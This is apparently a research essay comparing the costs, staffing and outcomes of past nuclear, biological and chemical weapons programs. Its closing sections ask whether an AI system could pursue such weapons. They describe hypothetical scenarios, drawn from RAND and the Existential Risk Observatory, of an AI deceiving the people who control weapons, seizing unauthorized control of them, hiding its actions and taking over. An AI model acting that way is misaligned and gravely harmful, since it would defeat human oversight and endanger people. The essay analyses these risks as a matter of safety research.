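Hymans attributes the decline to management. Scientists and engineers work well when they have autonomy and professional pride. Rulers who run the state through personal loyalty tend to interfere, unintentionally eroding both. States with rule-bound institutions can better withstand a meddling leader. On this view, a bigger budget cannot make up for bad management.

His evidence comes from detailed studies of Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina, with shorter ones of Libya, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran. China and Yugoslavia contrast most sharply. The Carnegie Endowment describes how Mao gave the Chinese program high priority and a gifted manager, Nie Rongzhen, who was free to run it. China tested a bomb after about five years of work. After India's test in 1974, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb, but they never did.

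Two reviewers of Hymans's book question his explanation. Gaurav Kampani is not convinced that bad, meddling leaders caused the failures, and Matthew Fuhrmann thinks the book should have looked harder at other explanations. Sagan's objection is probably the strongest. North Korea, a clear example of personal rule, produced fissile material and tested a bomb despite sanctions. Iraq's government was corrupt and its officials exaggerated their progress out of fear, yet inspectors found the country much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated.

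The totals also depend on what counts as a program. Hymans lists seven early successes but leaves out Egypt, and including it would make the record seven out of eight. His ten later programs include Iran's, whose outcome was still undecided when he wrote.

Money could also explain part of the slowdown, since smaller economies may have taken longer. By Pollack's figures, six of the seven countries that succeeded early had economies of about $345 billion or more in 1990 dollars. The three that succeeded later, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, had economies of $139 billion or less. Israel is the main exception. It had the smallest economy on the list but built its first devices less than ten years after its contract with France. Later programs also faced stricter export controls, so the comparison mixes at least three causes.

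*Unclear Physics*, by the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, compares the failed nuclear weapons programs of Iraq and Libya. She spent years in archives and interviewed scientists and decision makers from both countries, according to the Wilson Center. In her account, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi weakened their states to keep power in their own hands. Saddam split up the Iraqi state and Gaddafi dismantled Libya's, according to *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a summary from CISAC, the Stanford research center where she had worked. She argues that their weak institutions left both leaders unable to properly supervise a large technical project.

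Hymans thinks rulers interfered too much, while Braut-Hegghammer thinks they could not tell what was going on, but both agree that money was not the problem. Asmussen, in *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, a Norwegian review of her book, calls the Iraqi and Libyan programs well financed. A physicist writing in the New York Review of Books thought that Libya had the money and Iraq had both the money and the scientists.

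Braut-Hegghammer also argues that neither leader made the bomb his top priority, according to a summary of a talk she gave at VCDNP, a nonproliferation center in Vienna. That is easier to accept for Libya than for Iraq, which kept increasing its spending while deep in debt from the war with Iran and whose program ended because of another war. If the inspectors' estimate was right, Iraq would have had enough material for a bomb between mid-1992 and mid-1993, 11 or 12 years after its secret enrichment effort began in 1981. That would have been faster than Hymans's average for the later successful programs. Iraq still had to finish designing the bomb, but it is weaker evidence for institutional failure than Libya.

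### Biological programs and tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University makes a similar argument about biological weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argues that gathering the right information and experts does not guarantee a weapon, and that success depends on less tangible factors. Her 2014 book of the same name identifies the lack of specialized knowledge as the greatest barrier. Living organisms respond to how people handle them and behave unpredictably, so written instructions are less useful than experience.

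For *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and used archives on several programs, including terrorist ones. According to the publisher's summary, she found that programs rarely achieved the expected results "whatever the magnitude of investment". The contents list shows that her chapter on the United States is subtitled "Scientific Progress, Operational Failure" and the one on the Soviet Union is called "Failed Integration".

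Four reviews published by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, agreed that the book had broadened the field, and *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (2016) praised it for correcting exaggerated claims about how easily such weapons spread. The most serious challenge to its argument is Ken Alibek's claim that the Soviet program was a success. Even Milton Leitenberg, who disputes much of what Alibek says, accepts that the Soviet Union produced a stockpile of the older weapons. The money therefore paid for large amounts of what Soviet scientists already knew how to make, but for very little that was new.

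The idea that some skills can't be written down is older than her work. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes the standard definitions from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and copied. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be, so people have to learn it through practice and from each other.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of the weapons' development and spread, along with designers' recollections, to argue that nuclear weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge. They argued that if all design work stopped and nobody trained successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them. Dependence on tacit knowledge would also limit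 what a buyer could get for money. The argument is still influential. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament harder to reverse.

An American experiment in the 1960s is the best-known evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, picked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to see whether they could design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how they did it. The result suggests that a small group can work out a design without help from experienced designers.

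It doesn't refute the whole argument, though, because the three already had research training in physics, which is itself partly tacit, and they never had to build or run anything. Britain is a better counterexample. Its Los Alamos veterans gave it more of the tacit knowledge than the Soviet Union had, but it took longer to test a bomb.

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's professional journal, Dennis asks how essential tacit knowledge is. His list of what a country needs includes fissile material, scientists, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A program that lacks just one of these will stall, and the missing one can differ from country to country.

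### The programs side by side

The table sets out the programs covered in the earlier sections. The sums are in then-year dollars where possible, and several are rough.

| Program | Funds | Years | Staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, nuclear | $1.89 billion | 1942–45 | 125,000 at peak | Bombs in three years |
| Soviet Union, nuclear | About 7.5 billion rubles of investment | 1945–49 | 595,000 by the early 1950s | Bomb in four years |
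| Israel, nuclear | $80–100 million to France, plus costs at home | 1957–67 | No reliable count | First devices in under ten years |
| South Africa, nuclear | 800 million rand, or $250 million to $1 billion | 1970–89 | About 1,000 over the program's life | Six bombs |
| Pakistan, nuclear | $500 million to $1.8 billion | 1972 to the 1980s | No reliable count | Usable weapon by 1990 |
| North Korea, nuclear | $1.1–1.6 billion, including later tests | 1970s–2006 | About 3,000 specialists | First test in 2006 |
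| Iraq, nuclear | $5–10 billion | 1981–91 | 7,000 to 27,000 | No weapon |
| Libya, nuclear | About $100 million to the Khan network, plus other purchases | 1970s–2003 | Few trained people | No weapon and no enriched uranium |
| United States, biological | $600–720 million for 1951–69 | 1942–69 | 3,900 at wartime peak | Small stock of doubtful value |
| Soviet Union, biological | Perhaps $580–670 million a year by the late 1980s | 1970s–1992 | About 60,000 | Large stocks of older weapons |
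| Iraq, chemical | Perhaps $690 million | 1978–91 | 1,500–2,000 | Heavy use in war |
| Iraq, biological | At least $76 million | 1985–91 | About 100 | Filled weapons with poor delivery |
| Aum Shinrikyo, chemical and biological | Perhaps $20–40 million | 1990–95 | Several hundred | Two deadly sarin attacks, no known harm from germs |

The nuclear programs that spent more did not always achieve more. Iraq spent at least five times as much as South Africa, even at the exchange rate that gives the highest South African figure, yet it built no bombs while South Africa built six. Iraq also spent well over twice the highest estimate for Pakistan.

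Libya looks like an even stronger example of a program that had money but no results. It had oil income and bought from the same network as Iran, but it never unpacked much of what it bought. Those unused purchases are the clearest sign in any of these cases that something other than money held a program back.

The payments by Israel and Libya look similar only before adjusting for inflation. Israel paid $80 to $100 million in 1960 dollars, or roughly $470 to $580 million in 2000 prices. Libya spent its $100 million around 2000, so it paid about a fifth as much. French engineers also built Israel's reactor, whereas Libya received crates of equipment. Libya's program therefore shows that a country with money can still lack the people to use what it buys, but it does not show that Libya spent more than a successful program did.

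Of the nuclear programs, Israel's came closest to being held back mainly by money. Israel had very little of the foreign currency that France wanted, and private donors supplied about half.

### Countries that never started

All the programs in the table had enough money to start. A country that decided against a program because of the likely cost would not appear in it, so the table could understate the importance of money. This is the most serious objection to conclusions drawn from case studies.

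Statistical studies partly show whether a lack of money held programs back, because they include countries that never started one. Singh and Way found that proliferation goes with economic development, as one would expect if poverty kept many countries out. But a very poor country usually also lacks scientists and industry, and has few reasons to want a nuclear arsenal.

Statements by politicians are not much help either. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with two quotations. In the first, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, as prime minister of Pakistan, said that his country would not "hazard our economic future" on a nuclear program if it had enough conventional arms. He had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb in 1972, and his remark reads more like a bid for weapons from abroad than a calculation of cost. In the second, a Brazilian navy minister called it stupid to build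 a bomb because "we have no threats", a reason unrelated to money.

Cost probably keeps out the smallest and poorest countries. But Pollack's list shows that $17 billion of output in 1990 dollars was enough for Israel, and most countries have larger economies than that today, so price alone can't explain why most of them have not tried. Cost is a bigger obstacle for groups without a state. Even the lowest price a government has claimed for a nuclear arsenal, $250 million, would have been most of what Aum Shinrikyo probably owned.

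### What money can buy

Higher spending can speed up a weapons program. The United States and the Soviet Union spent heavily and finished much faster than Israel or South Africa, though part of the gap arose because the larger programs also had the best scientists and the highest priority.

Speed matters because outsiders cut several programs short, and a program that finished sooner might have escaped. War ended Iraq's program, Libya gave its program up under pressure after a seizure, and police ended Aum's. The argument is plausible for Iraq but weak for Libya, which was still far from a weapon after three decades.

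Money can also pay for trying several methods at once, as it did in the United States and Iraq. This protects a program against picking the wrong method but divides its experts among more projects. The approach suited the United States, which had plenty of experts, better than it suited Iraq.

The strongest version of the argument that money held programs back concerns foreign help. Sagan points out that no country has built nuclear weapons entirely by itself. Even the United States relied on scientists from Europe. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analyzed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats.

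But much of this help was not for sale at a market price. Governments shared reactors, training and materials for political or commercial reasons, and often for peaceful purposes. China helped Pakistan because the two governments were friendly, and France chose to build Israel's plant. Countries that apply for civil help may also already be building up their own expertise, so the association may overstate the help's effect.

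### Nuclear programs compared with chemical and biological ones

Nuclear weapons programs seem to need a minimum amount of money, beyond which extra money has mostly made them faster. No government has claimed to have built a nuclear weapon for less than a few hundred million dollars, and a country that can't raise that much, or can't raise it in foreign currency, can't complete a program. Among countries that could pay, success depended more on whether they had trained people, a government that could manage a long industrial project, and enough years without interruption. It is uncertain how much each of these mattered, because there are only about ten successes and most of the failures had more than one problem.

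Chemical weapons take much less money to develop than nuclear weapons. Aum made a nerve agent with a budget that would not have paid for a small nuclear site. A lack of money could have limited a group much poorer than Aum, but for both Aum and Iraq the supply of trained chemists seems to have mattered more.

Biological programs give the least support to the idea that lack of money held weapons programs back. The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq built production plants fairly quickly once they had funding, and their remaining difficulties were scientific and military.

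## Support from the state that budgets leave out

Every government that built weapons of mass destruction also gave its program land, scarce materials, forced labor, guards, legal cover or other support that the program didn't pay for. Published totals leave out most of this support, so they understate what the programs used. Estimators can add the market value of some of it, but the rest had no price because nobody outside a government could have bought it.

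### Land

The U.S. Army paid for the land it took for the Manhattan Project, but on terms no private buyer could have got. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the Secretary of War take property by condemnation, a court process in which the government can occupy land first and settle the price later. The Army asked a federal court for the Oak Ridge site on 6 October 1942 and had the right to occupy it the next day.

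The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the Manhattan Project, recorded in its official history that 55,180 acres at Oak Ridge cost $2,585,470, or about $47 an acre. That was 21 percent more than the first appraisals, because negotiators and juries raised many of the prices. According to a local history from Y-12, a government plant, it was still well below what the farmers needed to replace their land and homes.

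Other public bodies covered part of the cost. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, let the Army use 1,820 acres free of charge. The Public Roads Administration paid to move state highways, and the Army paid one dollar for Roane County's roads. The Army charged its own expenses for acquiring the land to a general account for military projects, and the District's historians could not separate them. The counties also lost tax revenue. Anderson County gave up one-seventh of its land, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia. At the rates the District recorded for sample farms, property tax on the whole site had been roughly $20,000 a year.

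At Hanford the Army controlled about 428,000 acres but bought less than a third of them, for $5,143,462 by the Manhattan District's count. The Army leased another 189,000 acres for about $20,000 a year, and the federal government already owned some 71,000. The Army also paid the owners of another 40,660 acres a total of $223 to agree not to do anything on their land that would increase the area's population.

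The Army also took much of the land long before it finished paying for it. An Army memorandum published by the National Security Archive (1944) covers about 1,200 Hanford tracts that the government had condemned, mostly in the summer of 1943. By March 1944 the government had made final payments on 9 percent of them and partial payments on another 18 percent. The remaining owners were in effect lending the Army the value of their farms. Courts often doubled the compensation later, according to the National Park Service. According to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, the Army also barred the tribes who had long used the area from returning. The District's cost estimate does not include that loss.

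Political support mattered too. Landowners complained to Congress, and in June 1943 President Roosevelt asked his Cabinet whether the plant could go somewhere else, because the country feared food shortages. According to OSTI's *Hanford Site Acquisition*, an Energy Department history, General Groves told the Secretary of War that no other site would do as well, and the Secretary reassured the president the same day.

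### Materials and first call on supplies

The Y-12 enrichment plant needed huge electromagnets, and copper for their windings was scarce, so the Treasury lent the project 14,700 tons of silver. Y-12's *Our Hidden Past* values the silver at $600 million. Berkeley Lab, which developed the enrichment process, calls the loan "a solution possible only in wartime."

The $600 million valuation is open to question. It implies a price of about $1.40 an ounce, close to the government's official value of $1.29 for silver in coins. At the wartime market price of about 45 cents, the loan would be worth some $190 million. But nobody could have bought that much silver at the market price, since it was well over a year's output from all the world's mines.

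The copper that the silver replaced would have cost about $3 million at the wartime controlled price of 12 cents a pound. The project could easily have afforded it, but the country didn't have enough copper to spare.

The Treasury took decades to get its silver back. It asked every year, and the Atomic Energy Commission always replied that the silver was vital to the work, according to Y-12's *Ivory (soap) Flakes and historic artifacts*. The last 67 tons stayed in use until 1970. Groves had insisted that workers scrub everything the silver touched so that no shavings were lost.

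The project also got priority for scarce supplies and equipment. The wartime government ranked orders by urgency, and manufacturers had to fill the most urgent first. According to the Manhattan District's 1947 volume on priorities, officials kept the project's general rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. From September 1942, however, the District could give individual orders the top rating, AAA. From June 1943 it could buy machine tools without the approval that other buyers needed. The government also issued hundreds of special orders telling particular manufacturers to keep or move up the project's work.

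The District's historians concluded that without its priority "the project could not have succeeded." They were defending privileges that other war programs had resented, but the copper shortage supports their conclusion. This kind of help adds nothing to a budget, because the project paid the ordinary price for whatever it received. Other war programs waited longer for their own orders as a result.

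### Labor that could not leave

The Soviet project relied on forced labor. In the early 1950s its main builder had a combined workforce of 260,000 prisoners, military builders and hired workers, but the total does not show how many were prisoners. If half were, and the project had paid them the average Soviet wage of about 7,700 rubles a year, its costs would have risen by about 1 billion rubles a year, a fifth to a quarter of the yearly investment planned for 1950–54. The real saving was smaller, because the state had to feed, house and guard the prisoners, and some of those costs may have reached the project's accounts.

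Prisoners could not quit, unlike the builders at Hanford, a fifth of whom left every month. Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that he suspects few Soviet workers could leave over pay or conditions.

The American government could not hold workers in the same way, but it could decide whom to draft, a power no private employer had. It exempted only people who were hard to replace, and even young scientists at Los Alamos needed deferments. Construction workers had less protection, and 6 percent of those who resigned at Hanford had been drafted or enlisted. In May 1944 the War Department and the War Manpower Commission, which set priorities for civilian labor, agreed that finishing the plants ranked above every other activity in the country.

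The Manhattan Project also used some prison labor. In July 1943 the Army expelled the last landowners from the central part of the Hanford site on two days' notice, and inmates of a federal prison harvested the crops left in the fields. This further angered the former owners.

### Guards, secrecy and the law

Pakistan's enrichment laboratory at Kahuta shows that a weapons program can receive protection funded from other budgets. A.Q. Khan said in 2011 that the army ran the plant's logistics and security and checked every item that entered or left. In the early 1980s, two intelligence services also watched the road between Kahuta and Islamabad's airport and reported every shipment to army headquarters, according to the journalists Sethi cites. These soldiers' and agents' pay would normally have come from military and intelligence budgets, and nobody has published a figure for it. Khan's estimate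 of $20 to $25 million a year for his laboratory almost certainly leaves it out.

Military control also made it easier to hide money. By the same account, Pakistan covered much of the gap between Kahuta's official budget and its real spending by diverting American aid meant for the war in Afghanistan. A British diplomat described charities, schools and health groups that were military fronts and passed the money on. If this is right, American accounts recorded part of the laboratory's cost as aid to the Afghan resistance. The claim rests on one book, and no financial records have confirmed it.

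Secrecy laws let a state punish anyone who reveals its program. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona site, described the site to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Italy, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The United States relied more on screening people before they started work. By 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests a month to check names, but these covered military work in general, so the bomb project's share is unknown. Oak Ridge and Hanford rejected a great many applicants.

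A state program also has little to fear from its own country's police. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for attempted espionage. An appeals court later overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Throughout the case he stayed in Pakistan and kept running Kahuta. Aum Shinrikyo's status as a religion gave it weaker protection, which delayed the police but did not stop them.

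Ordinary state business can also hide a program's purchases. Iraq bought through its ministries, and Biopreparat passed as a maker of medicines. At Oak Ridge, the Army first described the land it wanted as a camp and demolition range, so the first appraisals looked like routine military work. But at Hanford, landowners who could not learn the project's purpose came to believe that the Army was taking their farms for DuPont, which built the plant. The District's historians thought this rumor had hardened both owners and juries and raised the price of the land.

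### When protection fails

A government can protect a weapons program from its own police and courts, but not always from foreign attack. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad, before it had started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Jafar Dhia Jafar estimated the loss at almost $1 billion, about three times the price that press accounts usually give for the reactor, so he must have counted much more than the reactor itself.

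After the attack, Iraq hid its nuclear work, which made the new program more expensive. If Jafar was right that the strike prompted that program, as the timing suggests, then the strike led Iraq to spend at least five times what he said it had lost.

When the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, it knew of only a few of the country's nuclear sites, and inspectors found many more after the war. Iraq's new approach, concealment, had protected much of the program better than the army could have. Iraq lost the program anyway because the cease-fire gave inspectors the right to find and destroy what the bombs had missed.

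Iraq itself bombed Iran's half-built reactors in 1984 and 1985, and Sethi thinks these raids helped change Iran's view of the value of nuclear technology. In 2007 Israel destroyed a site in Syria that it suspected of making plutonium, though Syria called it an ordinary military installation. Estimates of what a bomb costs come mostly from programs that nobody attacked, so they leave out the risk of losing a plant and the cost of hiding one.

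### Adding the silver and the land to the bill

The Manhattan Project's recorded cost to the end of 1945 was $1,890 million. Groves's memoir, quoted in the Isegoria blog post *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), gives construction costs "exclusive of the value of silver." The table adds values for the silver and the land.

| Item | Amount added | Increase in the total |
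|---|---|---|
| Silver, as if the project had bought it for $600 million | $600 million | 32% |
| Silver, as three years' interest on $600 million at 2.5 percent | $45 million | 2.4% |
| Silver, as three years' interest on its market value of $190 million | $14 million | 0.8% |
| Land at both sites, at twice the price the Army paid | $8 million | 0.4% |

The Treasury got the silver back, so interest is a better measure of the loan than the full $600 million. The rate of 2.5 percent is about what the government paid on long-term borrowing during the war. Doubling the price of the land is generous to the owners, since the Army's total already includes many of the higher awards. With $45 million for the silver and $8 million for the land, the project cost about $1,943 million, or 2.8 percent more than the official figure.

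The things that can be priced therefore make little difference to the total. The more important support can't be priced:

- the right to occupy land before agreeing on what to pay for it
- first call on copper, steel and machine tools
- draft deferments for scientists
- the work of the FBI, and the secrecy that kept the project out of the newspapers
- the government's willingness to keep paying

The state's willingness to keep funding a project through large overruns was worth a great deal. The first construction estimate for the K-25 enrichment plant was $12 to $17 million, though for a much smaller plant than the one the Army built, which cost $458 million. In December 1942 the officials in charge told Roosevelt that the whole Manhattan Project would cost about $400 million. It cost nearly five times as much, and a private lender would probably not have kept funding a borrower whose estimates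 were that far off.

### Costs that only a state has

One objection is that the published totals may be too high as a guide for anyone else, because a government also pays for things a small group would not need. A group that wanted a single weapon would not build an arsenal or a fleet of bombers. It would also avoid official procedures, such as those that slowed the Army's land purchases at Hanford. The Army settled about 108 purchases a month there until the first condemnation trial began in October 1943. The rate then fell below 7 a month and recovered only after April 1944, when the War Department and the Department of Justice agreed to relax the limits on settling out of court. At the end of 1946, 237 cases were still open.

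The objection is right about yearly military budgets, which mostly pay for large forces that already exist, but it applies much less to the cost of a first weapon. The Manhattan Project's total excludes the bombers, and South Africa's declared cost includes almost nothing for delivery. Government overhead was 2 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, so eliminating it would have saved less than counting the silver and the land would add to the total. At least 74 percent of the spending went to making fissile material, and a small group could not avoid that expense by having fewer officials.

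For chemical and biological weapons the objection is stronger, because the plants can be small and armies have demanded far more than a terrorist group would. The American biological program spent years on field tests and reviews to satisfy the military, and Aum Shinrikyo skipped that work. But Aum had to hide its own work, and the usual $10 million estimate for its sarin plant leaves out what Aum lost each time it dismantled or disguised its facilities for fear of the police.

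## What the figures imply for an AI system seeking such weapons

Some researchers worry that an AI system might one day try to get weapons of mass destruction without anyone directing it. Here, "try" means only that the system's actions work toward getting the weapons, whether or not it wants anything. No such case is known. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (2026) found no public evidence that an AI agent, a system that can act through software on its own, had started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or made a dangerous germ.

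The cost of past programs suggests a reassuring argument with three premises:

1. An AI that sought such weapons would need a program like the ones governments have run.
2. The program would cost an AI about as much as it cost them.
3. An AI could not gather that much money and keep it hidden.

Together, these three premises would mean that an AI could not get the weapons, but each has a weakness. If any of them is false, the historical budgets don't rule out an AI succeeding, though that wouldn't show that it could.

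### Weapons that already exist

An AI would need its own program only if it wanted its own weapons. Nine governments already have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Several governments probably also have offensive biological and chemical programs, according to the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, cited in a post by the AI developer Anthropic about its safeguards. An AI that gained influence over the people in charge of these weapons would not have to build the factories that took most of the Manhattan Project's money. Past weapons budgets don't measure the cost of misleading or winning over someone who already has a weapon.

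History gives some reason to doubt that an AI system could easily buy a nuclear weapon. Governments have sold reactors, missiles and enrichment technology, but none is known to have sold a finished nuclear weapon. People who deal with such weapons also expect to be deceived. When A.Q. Khan's sellers approached Iraq in 1990, the head of its nuclear program suspected a trap and asked for a sample.

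*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, RAND Corporation, 2025) addresses part of this question by examining whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. It starts from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tests it by looking for such a scenario. It does not consider how likely an AI would be to try.

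Vermeer summarized the answer in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) as very hard, though not completely impossible. Even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world, he wrote, some people would probably survive. The team could not rule out extinction in every scenario it studied, but it concluded that none of them could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

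- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after society had collapsed

Money isn't on the list, although it might help with the second and third items.

The RAND team set a very high bar by studying extinction. A weapon that killed a hundred thousand people would not meet it, and none of the programs in the earlier sections came close to threatening the whole species. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) reports that RAND also warned that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

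The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply the next month. It made three main objections:

- RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods it studied.
- An AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 Germany bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. Once people had lost control, an AI could cause their extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.
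- The full report is more worrying than Vermeer's article. It describes three ways an AI could bring about the use of nuclear weapons and treats two of them as serious risks, deceiving the people who have authority over the weapons and gaining unauthorized control of the systems.

The objection about control matters most to the cost argument, because it would make the price of destroying humanity irrelevant. But the Rotterdam example is weaker than it looks, because the Dutch surrendered to a large army that had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities. The bombing of Rotterdam killed few people compared with the Dutch population, but Germany had spent years rearming to build the force that made its threat believable. An AI would need an equally believable threat to get the same effect.

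The reply is more convincing about the report's own findings. If two of the three nuclear scenarios are serious risks, existing weapons give an AI a way to avoid the cost of a program, and the size of the Manhattan Project's budget is no protection. RAND's conclusion that people would survive such a war is a separate matter. The Observatory also accepted that its scenarios were speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove them. The same is true of any estimate of how easily an AI could influence a government.

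The two sides also disagree about what to do. Vermeer supported research on AI safety but opposed shutting down AI development, because people value its likely benefits. The Observatory thought it irresponsible to wait and see.

### What free expertise would have saved

An AI that did need its own program could supply scientific and engineering advice at almost no cost, at any hour and in any quantity. Developers have not built a system that can replace all the experts in a weapons program, but assuming one exists helps us estimate how much of a past program's cost it would have removed.

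The Manhattan Project is the best example because its accounts are the most complete. Los Alamos cost $74 million and general research and development cost $70 million, which together made up $144 million of the project's $1,890 million. If an AI had done all of that work for free, the project would have cost 7.6 percent less.

That may understate the saving, because experts worked elsewhere in the project too. The table adds their work in steps. The last step assumes, for illustration, that a tenth of construction spending at the main factory sites paid for engineers' design work.

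| Work an AI does for free | Amount saved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos and all research and development | $144 million | 7.6% |
| The above, plus Clinton Laboratories | $171 million | 9.0% |
| The above, plus all government overhead | $208 million | 11.0% |
| The above, plus a tenth of construction spending on the factories and their utilities | $329 million | 17.4% |

Even in the last row, more than four-fifths of the cost remains, or about $18 billion in 1996 dollars, because free expertise would not have poured the concrete, generated the electricity or mined the uranium. The row also overstates the savings from free expertise, since Los Alamos spent half its money on buildings and equipment and much of the rest on work that people did by hand.

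Knowing in advance which method worked would have saved far more, since a project that made only plutonium would have cost about 37 percent of the actual total. But that knowledge has been public since 1945, so it would give an AI no advantage over any government.

The 8 percent figure measures what expertise cost, not how much it mattered. Libya paid about $100 million for equipment that its staff could not use. Better advice would hardly have changed the price, but it might have changed what Libya got for the money. In the case studies, a shortage of trained people and good management held programs back more often than a shortage of money. So an AI's help could make a government's nuclear program more likely to succeed without making it much cheaper.

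### What an AI would lack

Past budgets may also understate an AI's costs, because they leave out the land, legal cover and other support that governments gave their programs. An AI without a government behind it would have none of this support, and its program would be illegal everywhere.

Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had land, legal status and unpaid labor, twice dismantled or disguised its facilities for fear of a police search. An AI would also need people to do its physical work, and each of them could go to the police.

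The need for land, guards and secrecy would not hold back an AI that acted through a government, because the government would supply them, as governments have in past programs. The cost of a nuclear program is therefore most reassuring about an AI that has no government's support.

### Why skill matters more for biological weapons

Construction and one-off purchases took 73 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, but the construction listed in the Army's history of the American biological program comes to only about a fifth of what that program probably spent between 1951 and 1969. Most of the rest must have gone on staff, research, testing and running costs. The comparison is rough, because the list of construction projects may be incomplete and the total is extrapolated from a few years' budgets.

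Iraq's declared figures suggest the opposite, since Iraq spent $60 million of the $76 million on building one plant. But those figures left out much of what the program used, and the program relied on methods that other countries had developed decades earlier.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former weapons scientists support the American pattern. She found that the greatest barrier was specialized knowledge, much of it tacit. If she is right, AI's effect on the cost of biological weapons depends on whether it can replace that kind of skill. Evidence on this comes from studies of "uplift", which is how much more people can do with an AI system's help.

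### Uplift in the laboratory and at the computer

The largest laboratory test is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) of mid-2025, running without their safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet.

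For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference too small to show that AI helped or hindered them.

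Too few people finished for the trial to rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A statistical model combining the results for all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI hurt, to 2.62. The group with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

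The participants themselves were less favorable to AI, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching. But more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on tacit knowledge.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation for the weak result. With colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and at RAND, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice on a step that needed only a computer, so many participants began the hands-on work with the wrong plan. Models released in 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. The analysis cannot show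 how many of those participants would have succeeded with good advice, but the trial probably understates what newer models can do.

AI helps much more with work that needs no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four problem sets where the researchers could compare them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, also describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital work.

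Zhang and colleagues found that an AI often did better alone than with a novice. Uplift studies measure how people perform with an AI's help, whereas an AI seeking a weapon would already have the written knowledge and would need people to do the physical work. The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence on that problem. It suggests that in mid-2025 inexperienced people following an AI's instructions usually failed, even when given a fully equipped laboratory. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up the laboratory, so it doesn't measure how far AI would reduce the cost of either.

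### What the developers have found

AI companies test their own models for these abilities against thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI labels a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2025 it applied the label to GPT-5 as a precaution, as it already had to its ChatGPT agent, and said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the definition. In July 2026 it treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk.

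Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September, Anthropic judged the same of Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty."

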